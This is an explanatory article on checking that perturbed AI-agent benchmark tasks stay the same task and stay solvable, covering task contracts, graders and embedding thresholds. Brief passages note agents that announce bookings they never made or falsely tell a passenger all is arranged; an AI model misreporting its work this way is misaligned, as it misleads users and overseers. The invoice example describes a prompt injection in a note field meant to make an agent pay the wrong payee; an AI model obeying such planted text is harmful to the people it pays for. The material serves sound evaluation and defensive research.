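# Checking that perturbed tests of AI agents keep the same task and can still be solved

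## What a perturbation test assumes

A perturbation test measures how robust an AI agent is. Researchers take a published set of tasks, change something in each one (the wording of the request, the data, the tools), run the agent on both versions and record how far its success rate falls. They usually interpret a large fall as a sign that the agent is brittle, meaning that changes that shouldn't matter make it fail. That interpretation holds only if the changed task is still a fair test of the original, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

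### Agents, tasks and graders

The field has no standard definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Either definition works here. An agent is a language model that works through a job in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something, such as a search of flight schedules or a command that edits a reservation. A program called the harness passes the model's calls to the tools and returns the results. A test therefore scores the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

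A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a method of scoring them. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as a description in ordinary language, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier. The verifier is a function that inspects the state before and after the run and returns success or failure. "Grader" is the more general term, since some graders are language models or people.

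In an invented example, a passenger with a reservation from Boston to Denver writes to the airline's agent: "Please move my flight on 3 March to the morning departure on 5 March." The starting state is a database of passengers, flights and reservations. It lists exactly one Boston–Denver flight on the morning of 5 March, and that flight has free seats. The agent has one tool for looking up a reservation, one for searching flights, and one for rebooking, which takes a reservation number, a flight number and a date and makes the change. After the conversation ends, the grader checks the database. The agent passes if the reservation is on the new flight and nothing else has changed.

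Real benchmarks are similar. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built an airline agent of this kind, with a second language model playing the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. A run passes only if the final database is identical to one expected state and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The database is checked because an agent can announce a booking it never made. This scoring works only if each request has a single correct result, so Yao and colleagues wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read what happened and revised the script until they saw no ambiguity left.

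Benchmark makers often also keep a reference solution, a sequence of actions that they know works. For the flight, the steps are to look up the reservation, search for flights on 5 March, and rebook. A reference solution that passes the grader shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer.

### From a lower score to a brittle agent

The clean case is a task as published, and the perturbed case is the same task after a deliberate change. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as a matched pair. It alters one source of information, keeps the harness and the other sources unchanged, and attributes any difference in the result to that alteration. The measured drop is the success rate on clean cases minus the success rate on perturbed cases. An agent that finishes 80 of 100 clean cases and 60 of the 100 perturbed ones has a measured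 drop of 20 percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead divides perturbed success by clean success and caps the ratio at 1, which gives 0.75 here. The ratio avoids making a weak agent look robust just because it has few successes to lose.

Both numbers rest on the same argument. The agent could do the original task, and the perturbed case is the same task with a difference that should not matter, so if the agent now fails, the difference caused the failure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the second premise openly in *AgentNoiseBench*. The noise they inject may make a task harder but must leave it solvable, and they attribute failures to the agent's fragility only on that condition. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) remark in *What Counts as the Same Task?* that researchers rarely state this assumption.

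Chance can also produce a drop in the success rate. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of moving the flight under either wording. If it runs each version once, it will pass the clean version and fail the perturbed one about 19% of the time, and do the opposite just as often, so the differences cancel over many tasks. They don't cancel if a researcher keeps only the tasks that the agent passed on its single clean run. The clean success rate is then 100% by construction while the perturbed rate is still 75%, so the 25-point drop comes from how the tasks were selected rather than from the change of wording. Running both versions several times on every task avoids this.

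### One flight request, five changes

The simplest change is to reword the request, for example as "Could you put me on the 5 March morning flight? I can't make the 3rd any more." Both wordings should produce the same final database, whatever steps the agent takes, which is Gupta's criterion for calling two descriptions equivalent. An agent that reliably handles the original and reliably fails this one has a real weakness. But this conclusion depends on careful rewording. If the new version were "get me to Denver by 5 March", a flight on the 4th would satisfy it, but an agent that booked one would fail a grader that still requires the 5th.

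Another perturbation renames a field of the rebooking tool from "date" to "departure date". Agents receive a description of each tool along with the request. If the description uses the new name, the agent has all the information it needs, and a failure is its own fault. Rabanser and colleagues count renamed parameters among the changes that preserve meaning. If only the tool has changed and the description still shows the old name, any agent's first call will fail. A competent agent will correct the call if the error message names the missing field. If the message only reads "error", the agent has to guess, and it is hard to justify blaming it for failing. Xu and colleagues create such mismatches on purpose, but they keep a changed case only if there is still a way to complete the task.

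Deleting the date is a bigger change. "Please move my flight to another morning" fits dozens of flights, so the agent should ask which one the passenger means. If the simulated passenger's script still contains the date, the agent can get it with one question, and an agent that picks a day without asking is at fault. Xu and colleagues handle missing information this way, with the simulated user supplying the detail only after the agent requests it. If the date has also been removed from the script, or the benchmark gives the agent nobody to ask, the agent can pass only by a lucky guess, and failing is not evidence against it.

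*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what counts as passing. When a needed detail is missing, the agent passes if it asks or declines and fails if it acts. It earns credit for a pair only if it also acts on the complete version. This is a sound test of a different ability, so subtracting its score from the clean score would not measure how much the agent's ability to move flights dropped.

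When the rebooking tool is permanently disabled, the agent cannot move the flight. Gupta separates faults that a retry can overcome, such as a timeout, from those it cannot, such as a suspended account, and the disabled tool is the second kind. The agent is not at fault for the unchanged reservation, but it might be at fault if it then tells the passenger that everything is arranged. A grader that checks only the database fails the agent whether or not it tells the passenger the truth.

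A claim that a task cannot be solved also needs checking. If the airline also had tools for cancelling reservations and making new ones, the agent could cancel the old reservation and book a seat on 5 March. The passenger would fly on the right day, but the database would hold a cancelled reservation and a new one, and a grader whose expected state came from a rebooking would reject that result. Before calling a case unsolvable, a researcher has to rule out every permitted route and decide which end states count as success.

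The last change adds an unrelated booking to the database, somebody else's trip from Seattle to Miami. The agent can do what it did before, but whether it passes may depend entirely on the grader. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), τ-bench compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from the contents of the database tables that can change. If the expected hash was computed before the Seattle booking was added, no run can match it, so every agent fails. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the grader in τ-bench's successor instead produces the expected state by replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database. This works as long as the fresh copy also contains the extra booking.

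The new booking also has to be unrelated to the request. If it takes the last seat on the 5 March flight, the request becomes impossible, and if it belongs to the same passenger, "my flight" could now refer to either of two flights. Even when the booking is unrelated, the agent looks up only one reservation and may never read the new row. Its success would then show little about how it handles irrelevant data. Shahriyar and colleagues use "exposure" to mean whether the changed content reached the agent, and they record it separately from whether the case is valid.

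### How a perturbed case goes wrong

A valid perturbed case keeps the same goal, states it clearly, can still be solved and is graded correctly. The flight request shows how a case can fail each of these conditions, and how a case that meets all four can still mislead.

| What happens | In the flight example | What a failure reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The goal changes | "By 5 March" replaces "on 5 March" | A right answer to a different request |
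| The request becomes ambiguous | The date is missing and nobody can supply it | A guess that went the wrong way |
| No solution remains | The only rebooking tool is dead | An impossible task |
| The grader misjudges | An extra booking upsets the fingerprint | A faulty pass mark |
| The task is valid but harder for anyone | The search tool shows one flight per page, over forty pages | Extra work, and perhaps a weakness too |

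Other researchers group these assumptions differently. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, from outcome validity, which means that a passing grade indicates success. The dead rebooking tool breaks task validity, and the stale fingerprint breaks outcome validity. Shahriyar and colleagues require that the facts defining the task stay unchanged, that the evaluation allows the edit, that the changed case is well-formed, and that the task can still be completed. They write these conditions into a task contract that a program can check before any agent runs.

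An invalid case can still be useful if it is labelled as something other than a robustness test. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) deliberately includes blocked tasks, pairs each with its feasible original, and labels them infeasible, ambiguous or trap. A trap is a task whose obstacle appears only after the agent has started work. Cases like these become a problem when they count towards a robustness score and are still graded by the original pass criterion.

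The forty pages of search results need more thought, since nothing about that case is unfair. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feasibility, whether a correct solution is reachable and the grader accepts it, from difficulty, the effort that a solution takes. A change can double the effort without affecting feasibility. Consider an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It finishes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a twenty-step task 67% of the time, a drop of 15 points, although it is no less reliable at any single step. A human clerk would also make more mistakes over forty pages.

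*Brittlebench* (2026) tries to separate sensitivity to wording from difficulty by using only changes that preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues accept added difficulty as part of the test. This is reasonable if the question is how well an agent will perform in messy conditions, since the drop then reflects its actual performance. But one would want to know how much the same change lowers the performance of a person or a different agent before calling the agent brittle.

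### Two errors in checking

The builder of a perturbation test has to decide which changed cases to keep, and can mistakenly keep an invalid case or reject a valid one.

Admitting invalid cases usually overstates brittleness, and by an amount that is easy to work out. Let c be the agent's success rate on clean cases, p its success rate on valid perturbed cases, and q the share of perturbed cases that nobody can pass. If the bad cases are otherwise typical, the measured drop is

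c − (1 − q)p = (c − p) + qp.

The first term is the real drop and the second is the error. With c at 80%, p at 70% and q at 10%, a real drop of 10 points is measured as 17. The error grows with p, so it is largest for the agents that cope best with perturbation, and it narrows the measured gap between them and other agents.

"Usually" is needed because some invalid cases are too easy. In the example of the dead rebooking tool, the grader might obtain its expected state by replaying the reference solution on the changed case. The replay would fail at the last step, so the expected state would be an untouched database. An agent that does nothing would then pass and appear more robust than it is, unless the grader also checks its messages.

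A flaw already in the clean case can hide a real weakness. If the clean grader rejects every answer, the agent fails both versions, and the difference between them is zero. Benchmarks do contain such defects, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes more generally that agents may lose marks because of a benchmark's faults.

Rejecting valid cases does the most harm when the rejections follow a pattern. Suppose half the perturbed cases reword the request and half rename a tool field. The agent passes 80% of the clean cases, 80% of the reworded ones and 40% of the renamed ones, so its overall pass rate drops by 20 points. Now suppose the builder checks each case by replaying the reference solution, whose saved steps use the old field name. Every renamed case fails the check and is removed, so the measured drop is zero and the test no longer shows the agent's one weakness. If the same number of cases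 had been rejected at random, the test would mainly have lost precision.

A test that drops a perturbed case should also drop the clean version of that case. Otherwise a change in the set of cases can look like a change in the agent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models that recommend medical triage, compares only the cases on which the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same after rewording, and recomputes the clean score over those same cases.

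Shahriyar and colleagues found both errors in commonly used checking rules, often enough to change what a score appeared to show about a model. Wrongly rejected cases are harder to catch than wrongly accepted ones. An invalid case that passes the check is still run, and someone who reads the run may notice that the passenger never gave a date. A valid case that the check rejects is never run, so nobody can notice the error unless the builder keeps the rejected cases and the reason for each rejection.

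## Deciding which changes leave the task the same

A builder who wants to avoid both errors needs a rule for deciding which perturbed cases to keep. Shahriyar and colleagues compare their task contract with two simpler rules, one that accepts any edit that leaves the data well-formed and one that accepts any edit that keeps the text numerically close to the original. In their experiments, both simpler rules accepted cases where the task had changed, and the closeness rule also rejected many fair tests.

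### What a contract contains

Shahriyar and colleagues describe a case as a triple z = (u, s₀, T), where u is the user's request, s₀ is the starting state of the environment and T is the set of tools. They write z′ for the perturbed case. Validity depends only on z and z′, so a program can determine it without knowing which agent will attempt the task.

The evaluator has to write down five things:

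- the protected facts P, which are values that must stay as they are, such as an amount of money;
- the protected relations R, which are links between entities, such as which payee an invoice names;
- the authorized outcome Q, which defines what completing the task means;
- the edit rules L, which name the parts of the case that a perturbation may touch;
- the accepted plans Π, which are the routes to the outcome that the evaluator is willing to count.

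Facts and relations need separate entries because an edit can preserve every value and still break a link. Suppose the address book holds payees A and B, and an edit switches the invoice's link from A to B. Both payee records are unchanged, but the money should now go to B.

A perturbed case is the same task when the facts, the relations and the outcome all match those of the clean case:

SameTask(z, z′) ⇔ P(z′) = P(z) and R(z′) = R(z) and Q(z′) ≡ Q(z).

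The sign ≡ means the two definitions of success accept the same end states. In the paper's small test models, the program checks this by comparing the definitions on every outcome in a domain declared in advance. It does not determine whether two arbitrary sentences ask for the same thing.

A perturbation can leave the goal intact and still remove every way of reaching it, so the contract has a separate condition for feasibility:

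F(z, z′) ⇔ there is a plan π in Π such that Exec(z′, π) ⊨ Q(z).

Here Exec(z′, π) is the result of running plan π on the perturbed case, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The plan runs in the changed environment, but the program checks the result against Q(z), the goal of the clean case. If the formula used Q(z′), a perturbation could make an impossible task feasible by loosening the goal.

The last ingredient is K, the check that the case is well-formed, with every required field present and readable. A perturbed case is valid when it passes all four checks:

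Valid(z → z′) = K(z, z′) and L(z, z′) and SameTask(z, z′) and F(z, z′).

The arrow shows that the comparison always runs from the trusted original to the changed case, even when a tester edits a case that somebody has already edited.

### An invoice under the four checks

In the paper's main example, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. The contract protects the amount, the currency and the link from the invoice to A, and accepts two payment routes, a primary and a backup.

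The most important perturbation is a hostile note. Prompt injection is an attack that hides text in the data an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. Here the text is in the invoice's note field and is meant to get the agent to pay B. K holds because a note field may hold any text, so the invoice is still well-formed. L holds because the edit changed only the note, which the rules permit. The task is the same because the amount, the currency, the payee link and the definition of success are unchanged. It is feasible because the primary route still delivers the money to A. The case is therefore valid, and an agent that pays B fails it.

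An edit that changes the trusted payee from A to B looks just as tidy but fails the same-task check. An agent that reads this invoice and pays B has acted sensibly on the data it received. Shahriyar and colleagues scored such cases against the original goal and the attacker's target, so under a looser same-task check that run would count as a successful attack.

The paper works through six edits in all. A case can fail more than one check, and the table names the relevant one.

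| Edit | Check that fails | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile note in the note field | None | Yes |
| Primary payment route disabled, backup still working | None | Yes |
| Instruction placed in a field closed to edits | Edit rules (L) | No |
| Payee changed from A to B | Same task | No |
| Required field deleted | Well-formedness (K) | No |
| Every approved route disabled | Feasibility (F) | No |

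The second row depends on the edit rules. The table uses broad rules that allow changes to routes as well as notes. The contract in the paper's main security study allows changes only to the note, so a disabled route fails L there even though the agent could still pay A.

For payments, a simple program applies the contract. It compares the account, amount, currency and record identifier with the trusted record, checks that the record still belongs to the task, and compares every field except the note. It then builds the authorized payment without taking any values from the note and checks that payment against the tool's format, which shows that the task can still be done.

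Shahriyar and colleagues also tested whether each part of the contract can catch something the others miss. They altered each of four workflows in five ways: changing a protected fact, swapping a protected relation, editing a forbidden field, disabling every accepted route, and widening the set of acceptable outcomes. Each alteration broke exactly one of the five conditions. Their main security study does not show that every part is needed, because the attacker there can edit only the note. When they removed any single requirement from that study's contract, the rest still rejected the same cases. An evaluator whose edits stay inside one harmless field could therefore use a much shorter contract.

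### Accepting any well-formed edit

Many benchmark makers mark certain fields as open to insertion and accept any edit to those fields as a test if the data stays well-formed. Shahriyar and colleagues call this the schema policy, where a schema describes which fields a record must have. They built 1,792 test cases from 64 tasks. The schema check removed the 128 cases with a deleted field but kept all 128 in which they had swapped a fact that defines the task. It misses such swaps because a record with a wrong fact, such as an invoice naming the wrong payee, still has all its fields.

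*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, provides evidence that a sensible benchmark could let a tester edit the payee. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Each setting has a state that holds the data of its applications, and some strings in that state are placeholders for hostile text. Each task has a reference solution, saved as tool calls, and a function that checks the outcome.

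A helper routine also uses the reference solution to place the attack. It looks up which tools the task needs and returns the placeholders that appear in their output, so the agent is likely to read the inserted text. This is a reasonable approach, but it steers the edits towards data that the task uses, and some of that data may define the task.

Shahriyar and colleagues found such a placeholder in the Slack setting, where one editable string is also a channel's identifier. In a separate audit, they appended text to every Slack placeholder, including this one, and replayed the reference solutions. Of 132 replays, 40 failed, across four tasks, because the saved calls no longer addressed the original channel. These counts are consistent with 12 tasks in 11 versions each, ten of them edited, and four tasks failing in every edited version. When the contract protected the identifier, every replay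 succeeded.

The failed replays do not by themselves settle whether the cases are valid. A saved sequence of calls can also break on a case that is still solvable, as it did on 32 of the 96 cases in another of the paper's experiments. The Slack cases are invalid because the user's request refers to a particular channel, and the edit changed what identifies it. If an agent asked to post in a channel finds only a similar name with extra text on the end, it may be sensible to post there or to ask the user, so neither choice reveals much about how well the agent resists hostile text.

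Shahriyar and colleagues credit *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) with finding the same fault earlier, in AgentDojo insertions that replaced information the task needed. The Slack audit covers one identifier in one of the four settings, and it counts failed replays, so it doesn't show how much published AgentDojo scores would change if the identifier were off limits. The repair only requires protecting one more fact, but somebody had to notice the identifier first, and nothing in the schema marked this string as different from the others.

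### Accepting any edit that stays close

The closeness rule is attractive because it needs no knowledge of the task. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The tester picks a threshold ε and accepts a perturbed case if its embedding lies within ε of the original's. Researchers who study attacks on language models have long limited their edits this way.

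Shahriyar and colleagues tested the rule on 96 tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control. They used 32 tasks to set thresholds and the other 64 for testing. Each task came in 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes, 2 swaps that change the task (such as a new payee) and 2 deletions of required fields. For each of four encoders (MiniLM, E5, BGE and MPNet), they set the threshold so that 95% of the 416 harmless edits to the first 32 tasks fell inside it. They did not use attack results to set the thresholds.

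They measured distance in two ways. The cosine distance compares one summary vector per text and equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The transport distance compares the texts token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Every token in a text gets equal weight, and the distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of tokens into the other:

d(x, x′) = min over γ of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x′)‖.

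Here hᵢ(x) is the vector for token i in text x, and γᵢⱼ is the share of weight that moves from token i to token j. With the transport distance and the 95% thresholds, the rule admitted the following numbers of test cases.

| Encoder | Harmless edits (of 832) | Valid hostile notes (of 640) | Task-changing swaps (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 804 (97%) | 450 (70%) | 128 (100%) |
| E5 | 800 (96%) | 352 (55%) | 96 (75%) |
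| BGE | 813 (98%) | 484 (76%) | 127 (99%) |
| MPNet | 792 (95%) | 350 (55%) | 112 (88%) |

The rule admitted 55 to 76% of the valid hostile notes and 75 to 100% of the swaps, which changed the task. With every encoder, it admitted a larger share of the swaps than of the valid notes.

This follows from the formula. In an invented example, an invoice has 100 tokens, three of which are the payee's name. Swapping the name affects about 3% of the total weight. Appending a 40-token note brings the text to 140 tokens, and the note carries 29% of the weight, all of which has to be moved from tokens in the original. The note therefore moves the invoice several times further than the swap does, although the swap changes who gets paid. A threshold loose enough to allow ordinary notes will allow almost any edit as small as a name change.

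Moving the threshold does not help much. With a tighter threshold for MiniLM, the rule admitted none of the 640 hostile notes but still admitted 32 of the 128 swaps. With a looser one, which admitted 99% of the harmless development edits, it admitted 463 notes and every swap. Shahriyar and colleagues also set the threshold using harmless filler text of the same length as one kind of hostile note, and the rule again admitted 463 notes and all 128 swaps. With cosine distance in place of transport distance, MiniLM's 95% threshold admitted only 273 of the 640 notes.

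Half of the swaps contain the same note as one of the hostile cases and differ from that case only in the protected field, so a tester can compare two invoices with identical notes and different payees. A rule that measures how much the whole text has changed would probably treat the two invoices the same way.

The error affects more than the number of admitted cases. Rescoring the same stored runs under the two rules changed how vulnerable one of the tested models appeared to be.

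### Why closeness cannot stand in for a protected fact

Shahriyar and colleagues prove a small theorem about when a distance threshold ε preserves a property g that matters, such as an invoice's payee. If every possible invoice is a dot, and a line joins any two dots whose distance is at most ε, the dots fall into connected groups, within which any dot can be reached from any other along the lines. A rule that allows every pair within distance ε preserves g on all those pairs if and only if g is constant within each group.

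If the two members of every allowed pair have the same payee, then no line joins two different payees. Following lines therefore never changes the payee, so the whole group shares one. Conversely, a line joins the members of any allowed pair, so they are in the same group. If each group has a single payee, they must have the same payee. The proof uses only the lines, so it works for any symmetric measure of distance.

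When the condition fails, some chain of small edits leads from an invoice for A to an invoice for B, and at least one edit in that chain changed the payee and passed the rule. Such chains are easy to imagine. "Harlow Ltd" and "Marlow Ltd" differ by one letter, and any general-purpose encoder will place two invoices that differ only in that name very close together. For the rule to be safe, every pair of invoices with different payees must be more than ε apart, however alike they are otherwise, while an invoice with a harmless note must stay within ε of the same invoice without it. An encoder could be trained to meet the theorem's condition for payees, but there is no reason to expect this of the usual encoders.

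The theorem covers all possible pairs, but the experiment compared each changed case with its fixed original, so we cannot predict from the theorem alone how many swaps a given threshold will allow. The theorem does explain why a better choice of ε is unlikely to make the rule work.

The same problem appeared earlier in image recognition. Researchers commonly test a classifier by changing an image's pixels within a fixed numerical bound, assuming that such small changes can't alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail for handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits within bounds that other researchers had used and asked people to label the results. When the changes were made by hand under the loosest bound, people's labels differed from the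 original digit 88% of the time. One published model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change within that bound, but it agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-made images. It kept giving the original answer, such as "3", after the image had changed to a different digit, such as a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that the problem has no easy general solution. A distance is aligned with the true labels if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are nearer than any input with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label, so building the distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. This condition is stricter than what a single threshold needs, but a similar difficulty applies to invoices. An encoder that reliably separated different payees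 would already have to identify who is to be paid, which is much easier to do by reading the payee field.

Independent evidence on text comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One production system was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original, but it raised none on 56 edits that broke the meaning. All 56 scored above 0.83, and the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60. One edit that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The system also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every edit in the test. By similarity score, it did worst on edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should", which are details that a task contract would list as protected facts.

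Frias's results also affect how to read the invoice experiment. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. Comparing the two therefore mixes up meaning with the amount of rewording, which makes encoders look worse than they are. When Frias matched the two kinds of edit for shared wording, embeddings from the two strongest encoders separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

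In the experiment of Shahriyar and colleagues, too, the swaps are short and the notes are long. The experiment shows that a single threshold on total distance is a bad way to tell whether the payee has changed, which an evaluator needs to know, because perturbation tests contain long harmless additions and short harmful swaps. It doesn't show that embeddings miss changes of payee. Frias reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds. The best cutoff for a given encoder shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how much wording the texts shared. A rule that corrected for shared wording reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on one set of test texts but only 53%, close to chance, on a second set written in a separate session. His corpora are small, with ten pairs in each condition and labels from one annotator, so the exact figures may not hold for other texts.

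### The same cases under three contracts

A contract replaces a vague judgement of similarity with explicit choices, and different choices give different answers. Shahriyar and colleagues measured how much the answers differ on 16 small office tasks, such as making a payment or delivering a report. Each task has two approved routes, a primary and a backup. The team made 12 versions of each task, 192 cases in total, and applied three specifications. Specification A accepts only the primary route, B accepts either route, and C accepts either route and ignores who the recipient is.

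| Group of cases | Number | Valid under A | Valid under B | Valid under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable by the primary route, task intact | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Solvable only by the backup route | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Recipient changed or added | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Both routes disabled, or another forbidden change | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 192 | 64 | 80 | 128 |

The number of valid cases doubles from A to C, though no case has changed. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about the 16 cases that are valid under B but not A. A suits someone who wants to know whether an agent can follow the standard procedure, and B suits someone who cares only that the report arrives. The 48 cases that become valid only under C are there because Shahriyar and colleagues deliberately left an important fact out of the contract to see what would happen. As a result, cases that send a report to the wrong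 person count as fair tests.

To make C that bad, Shahriyar and colleagues had to remove the recipient from the relation check, the comparison of outcomes and the goal of the feasibility check. Had they removed it from the relation check alone, another check could still have enforced it. This redundancy gives some protection against an author who forgets the recipient in one or two of these places.

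The flight request from the previous section requires a similar choice. If the agent can also cancel the reservation and make a new one, the evaluator has to decide whether that route belongs in Π. If it does, a case where the rebooking tool doesn't work is still feasible; otherwise, the case is invalid. The formulas don't settle this, but using them requires the evaluator to make the decision and record it, so others can dispute it.

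### What contracts cannot settle

A person has to write the contract and decide which facts matter, without guidance from the method. A program can confirm that the payee is unchanged only after someone has listed the payee. The Slack identifier went unprotected in a benchmark whose makers had thought hard about where to put hostile text, so other benchmarks probably have similar omissions. One team wrote all three specifications, so the differences between them do not measure how much independent evaluators would disagree about the same task. Measuring that disagreement would be useful and take little effort.

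The comparison with thresholds is also partly circular. Shahriyar and colleagues treat the contract's verdict as the truth and count every departure from it as an error, so the contract is correct by definition. This hardly matters for the payee swaps, because few people would insist that paying A and paying B are the same task. It would matter more for cases near the boundary, but the corpus contains few of them. The researchers also built the swaps themselves, as controls. An attacker who could edit only the note field could not have produced one, so a threshold applied only to note edits would have had no swaps to accept, although it would still have rejected many fair tests.

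All of these tasks are clearly structured. An invoice has fields, an access request names a person and a folder, and success is a definite end state. Shahriyar and colleagues deliberately chose such cases to show that the simple rules can fail, but did not estimate how often they fail in practice. None of the four checks covers the grader, so a valid case can still receive the wrong mark.

The method is hard to apply to open-ended work because the lists are hard to write. If a user asks for a short briefing on a competitor, for example, it is unclear which facts about the competitor are protected. The set of acceptable briefings has no obvious boundary, so the author cannot define Q in a way that lets a program compare it before and after an edit. Many tasks given to language models are like this, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026),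 a survey of a testing method that checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change in a known way. Shahriyar and colleagues suggest that such settings may need clarifying questions, learned checks or human judges, but they test none of these.

Rewording the request raises a related difficulty, even when the task is tidy. The main experiments keep the request fixed and change only the data around it. Gupta's criterion for rewordings is that both versions should lead to the same final state, which resembles the condition on Q. It is less work for the author, who does not have to list protected facts or permitted edits. But deciding whether both versions should lead to the same state depends on judging what each sentence means, which a contract for structured data can take for granted.

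A language model can judge each case, which avoids the need to write contracts. Xu and colleagues use a verifier with four checks that closely match the contract's. It checks that the edit changed only the intended source of information, that the goal is the same, that at least one path still reaches the expected result, and that the case runs. Cases that fail any check are regenerated. This approach scales to tasks that nobody has formalized, and it can account for meaning, which a comparison of fields cannot. The survey on metamorphic testing describes a corresponding danger when language models write the test relations, which can sound plausible but be logically invalid. Xu and colleagues publish no error rate for their verifier, so readers cannot tell how many changed tasks got past it.

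One of their own examples shows how easily that could happen. In their list of sample edits to a coding task, the incorrect user request changes the target branch from "main" to "release". A branch is a separate line of development in a code repository, so the edited request directs the agent to put its work somewhere else. Unless another part of the task still points to "main", an agent that follows the new request has done what the user asked. The verifier is instructed to reject any change that makes a different answer correct, which would rule out this edit, but it could misjudge the case. A contract that listed the branch as a protected fact would reject the edit every time.

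## Reworded instructions and missing information

The facts that an edit must preserve are spread through a request's wording, not stored in separate fields. Anyone rewording a flight request, for example, has to keep its date, its route and its preference for a morning flight.

### How an edit changes a request

Researchers mostly use the same few edits. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta groups them by intensity. The light setting swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders constraints. The medium setting adds irrelevant sentences, mid-request corrections and full paraphrases. Each kind of edit can either preserve the task or change it, as in these invented edits to "Please move my flight on 3 March to the morning departure on 5 March".

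| Edit | Keeps the goal | Changes it or leaves two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Move" becomes "switch" | "Flight" becomes "trip", which may include a return leg |
| Reordering | The new date comes before the old one | The two dates trade places |
| Irrelevant sentence | "I hope the weather holds" | "My sister flies on the 4th", which may sound like a preference |
| Correction | "5 April, sorry, 5 March" | "5 March, or maybe the 6th" |
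| Date format | "Two days later" | "Next Thursday", which can mean either of two dates |
| Paraphrase | "Put me on the 5 March morning flight instead" | "I'd rather fly on 5 March", which loses the morning |
| Omission | The old date goes, but the passenger has only one reservation | The new date goes, and nobody can supply it |

When a grader is strict, a slight change in an instruction's meaning can make an agent fail. One of Gupta's sample tasks is to book a meeting about "Review" at nine o'clock, and the grader accepts only a calendar entry that reads "Review". If a synonym rule changed the topic to "Assessment", the request would still make sense, but an agent that followed it would fail. Another task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris, with one flight priced at 500 and one at 300. If "cheapest" became "cheap", booking either flight would be defensible, but the grader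 accepts only the one at 300.

### Two rewrites of one booking

Rabanser and colleagues print some of the rewrites they used to test agents, so readers can check each detail. In one original instruction, the passenger wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, prefers economy class and a departure after 11 a.m., has three checked bags and doesn't want travel insurance.

A terse rewrite keeps all of this: the route, the date, the one-way ticket, economy class, the three checked bags and the refusal of insurance. It gives the time only as "after 11", but it also includes the passenger's preference not to leave very early, which makes clear that 11 means 11 a.m.

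A chattier rewrite drops the word "checked". The passenger now has "a few bags with me", three in total. Many readers would take these to be cabin bags, so an agent that books no checked bags has read the request reasonably, but a grader that expects three will fail it. The agent could ask, but a simulated passenger working from the rewritten script has no more information to give. The rewrite also turns a preference into a rule, since the passenger now wants nothing before 11 a.m. This changes what the agent should do if the only seats left are on a 10 a.m. flight, but not if a suitable later flight exists.

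Both rewrites come from a setting that Rabanser and colleagues call "strong". Their main results use a "naturalistic" setting, which imitates hurried typing with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their example for that setting comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census data. One rewrite names Paris, which saves the agent two reasoning steps. It also asks for "recent" data instead of the most recent, so an agent could reasonably answer from an older census and be marked wrong, because GAIA's grader accepts only one figure.

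### The earlier experience with adversarial text

Researchers who tested text classifiers had this problem years before anyone tested agents. Around 2020, a common test was the synonym attack, in which a program replaces words in a text with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, such as from "positive review" to "negative review". The attack's success rate was the share of texts for which it found such a change. Counting these as successes assumed that the altered texts still deserved their original labels.

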